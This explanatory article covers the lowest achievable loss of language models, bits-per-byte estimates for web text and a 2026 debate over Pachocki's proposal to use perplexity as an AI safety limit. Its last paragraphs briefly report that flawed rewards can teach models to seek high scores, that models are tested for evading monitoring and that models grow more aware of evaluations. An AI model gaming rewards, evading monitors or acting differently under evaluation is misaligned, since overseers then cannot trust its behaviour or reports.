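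Artificial text avoids the problem because researchers know the process that generated it. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points, each linked to about 13 others. The next point is always a random neighbour of the current one, so the lowest possible loss is about 2.6 nats, and extra context does not reduce it. The losses followed power laws much like those for language.

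### Estimates for recent web text

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits per byte, for web text from August 2026. Their range is 0.38 to 0.48 bits per byte. They chose recent text to reduce overlap with the models' training data.

This range leaves a lot of doubt about how good a strong model is. A model with a loss of 0.58 bits per byte would be 0.10 above the top of the range and 0.20 above the bottom, so its excess loss would be uncertain by a factor of two. The excess also shrinks slowly as models grow. With the floor at the central estimate, halving the excess took 9 to 38 times as many parameters, depending on the model family.

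Bits per byte are more useful than nats per token for comparing models that divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte passage is 400 nats, the loss is 1.6 nats per token when the passage contains 250 tokens and 2.0 when it contains 200. Either way, it is 0.4 nats per byte, or about 0.58 bits per byte. Texts still differ whatever the unit, so the lowest possible loss on web pages is weak evidence about the lowest possible loss on code.

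The lowest possible loss also depends on what information the input includes. Majumdar distinguishes uncertainty that more information would resolve, such as the contents of a codebase missing from the prompt, from uncertainty that no information could resolve, as in matters of taste. Retrieving relevant documents can therefore lower this minimum, even if the model gets no better at using the information it already had.

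### Loss as a limit on AI development

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this kind of loss to decide when developers should hold back (Pachocki, November 2026). He argued that much of modern AI's ability comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that developers should compare their progress by perplexity, the exponential of the log loss. A loss of 0.69 nats gives a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

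Pachocki proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on test text from OpenAI's own codebase, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further major changes at 0.68 to 0.70.

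Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of GPT-3.5's excess loss if that minimum were 0.6, but only 33% if it were 0.3. The published losses therefore show that the models have improved at predicting this text, but not how close they are to the best possible predictor.

The link between loss and ability is also hard to isolate. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but notes that many things improved over the same period, so the lower loss may not have caused those results. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came from training after pretraining.

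Companies need to use the same text and tokens to compare their models' losses. Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested using bits per byte and new shared test sets for wider comparisons. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. For example, a perfect predictor of a codebase would assign its programmers' usual bugs the same probability with which they occur.

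Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. The table gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability.

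| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki also accepts that reasoning in text before answering improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. They disagree about how much a set of limits should rely on loss, given that loss doesn't reflect these gains.

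Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss, and fears that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards could then teach models to seek high scores, as in the experiments on reward-seeking. Kaplan would rather test finished models for their capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up research, and place outside auditors inside the laboratories. Kaplan would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

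Stopping pretraining early might even favour models that behave worse. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as its pretrained models grew. Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of evaluations, which makes the trend harder to interpret.
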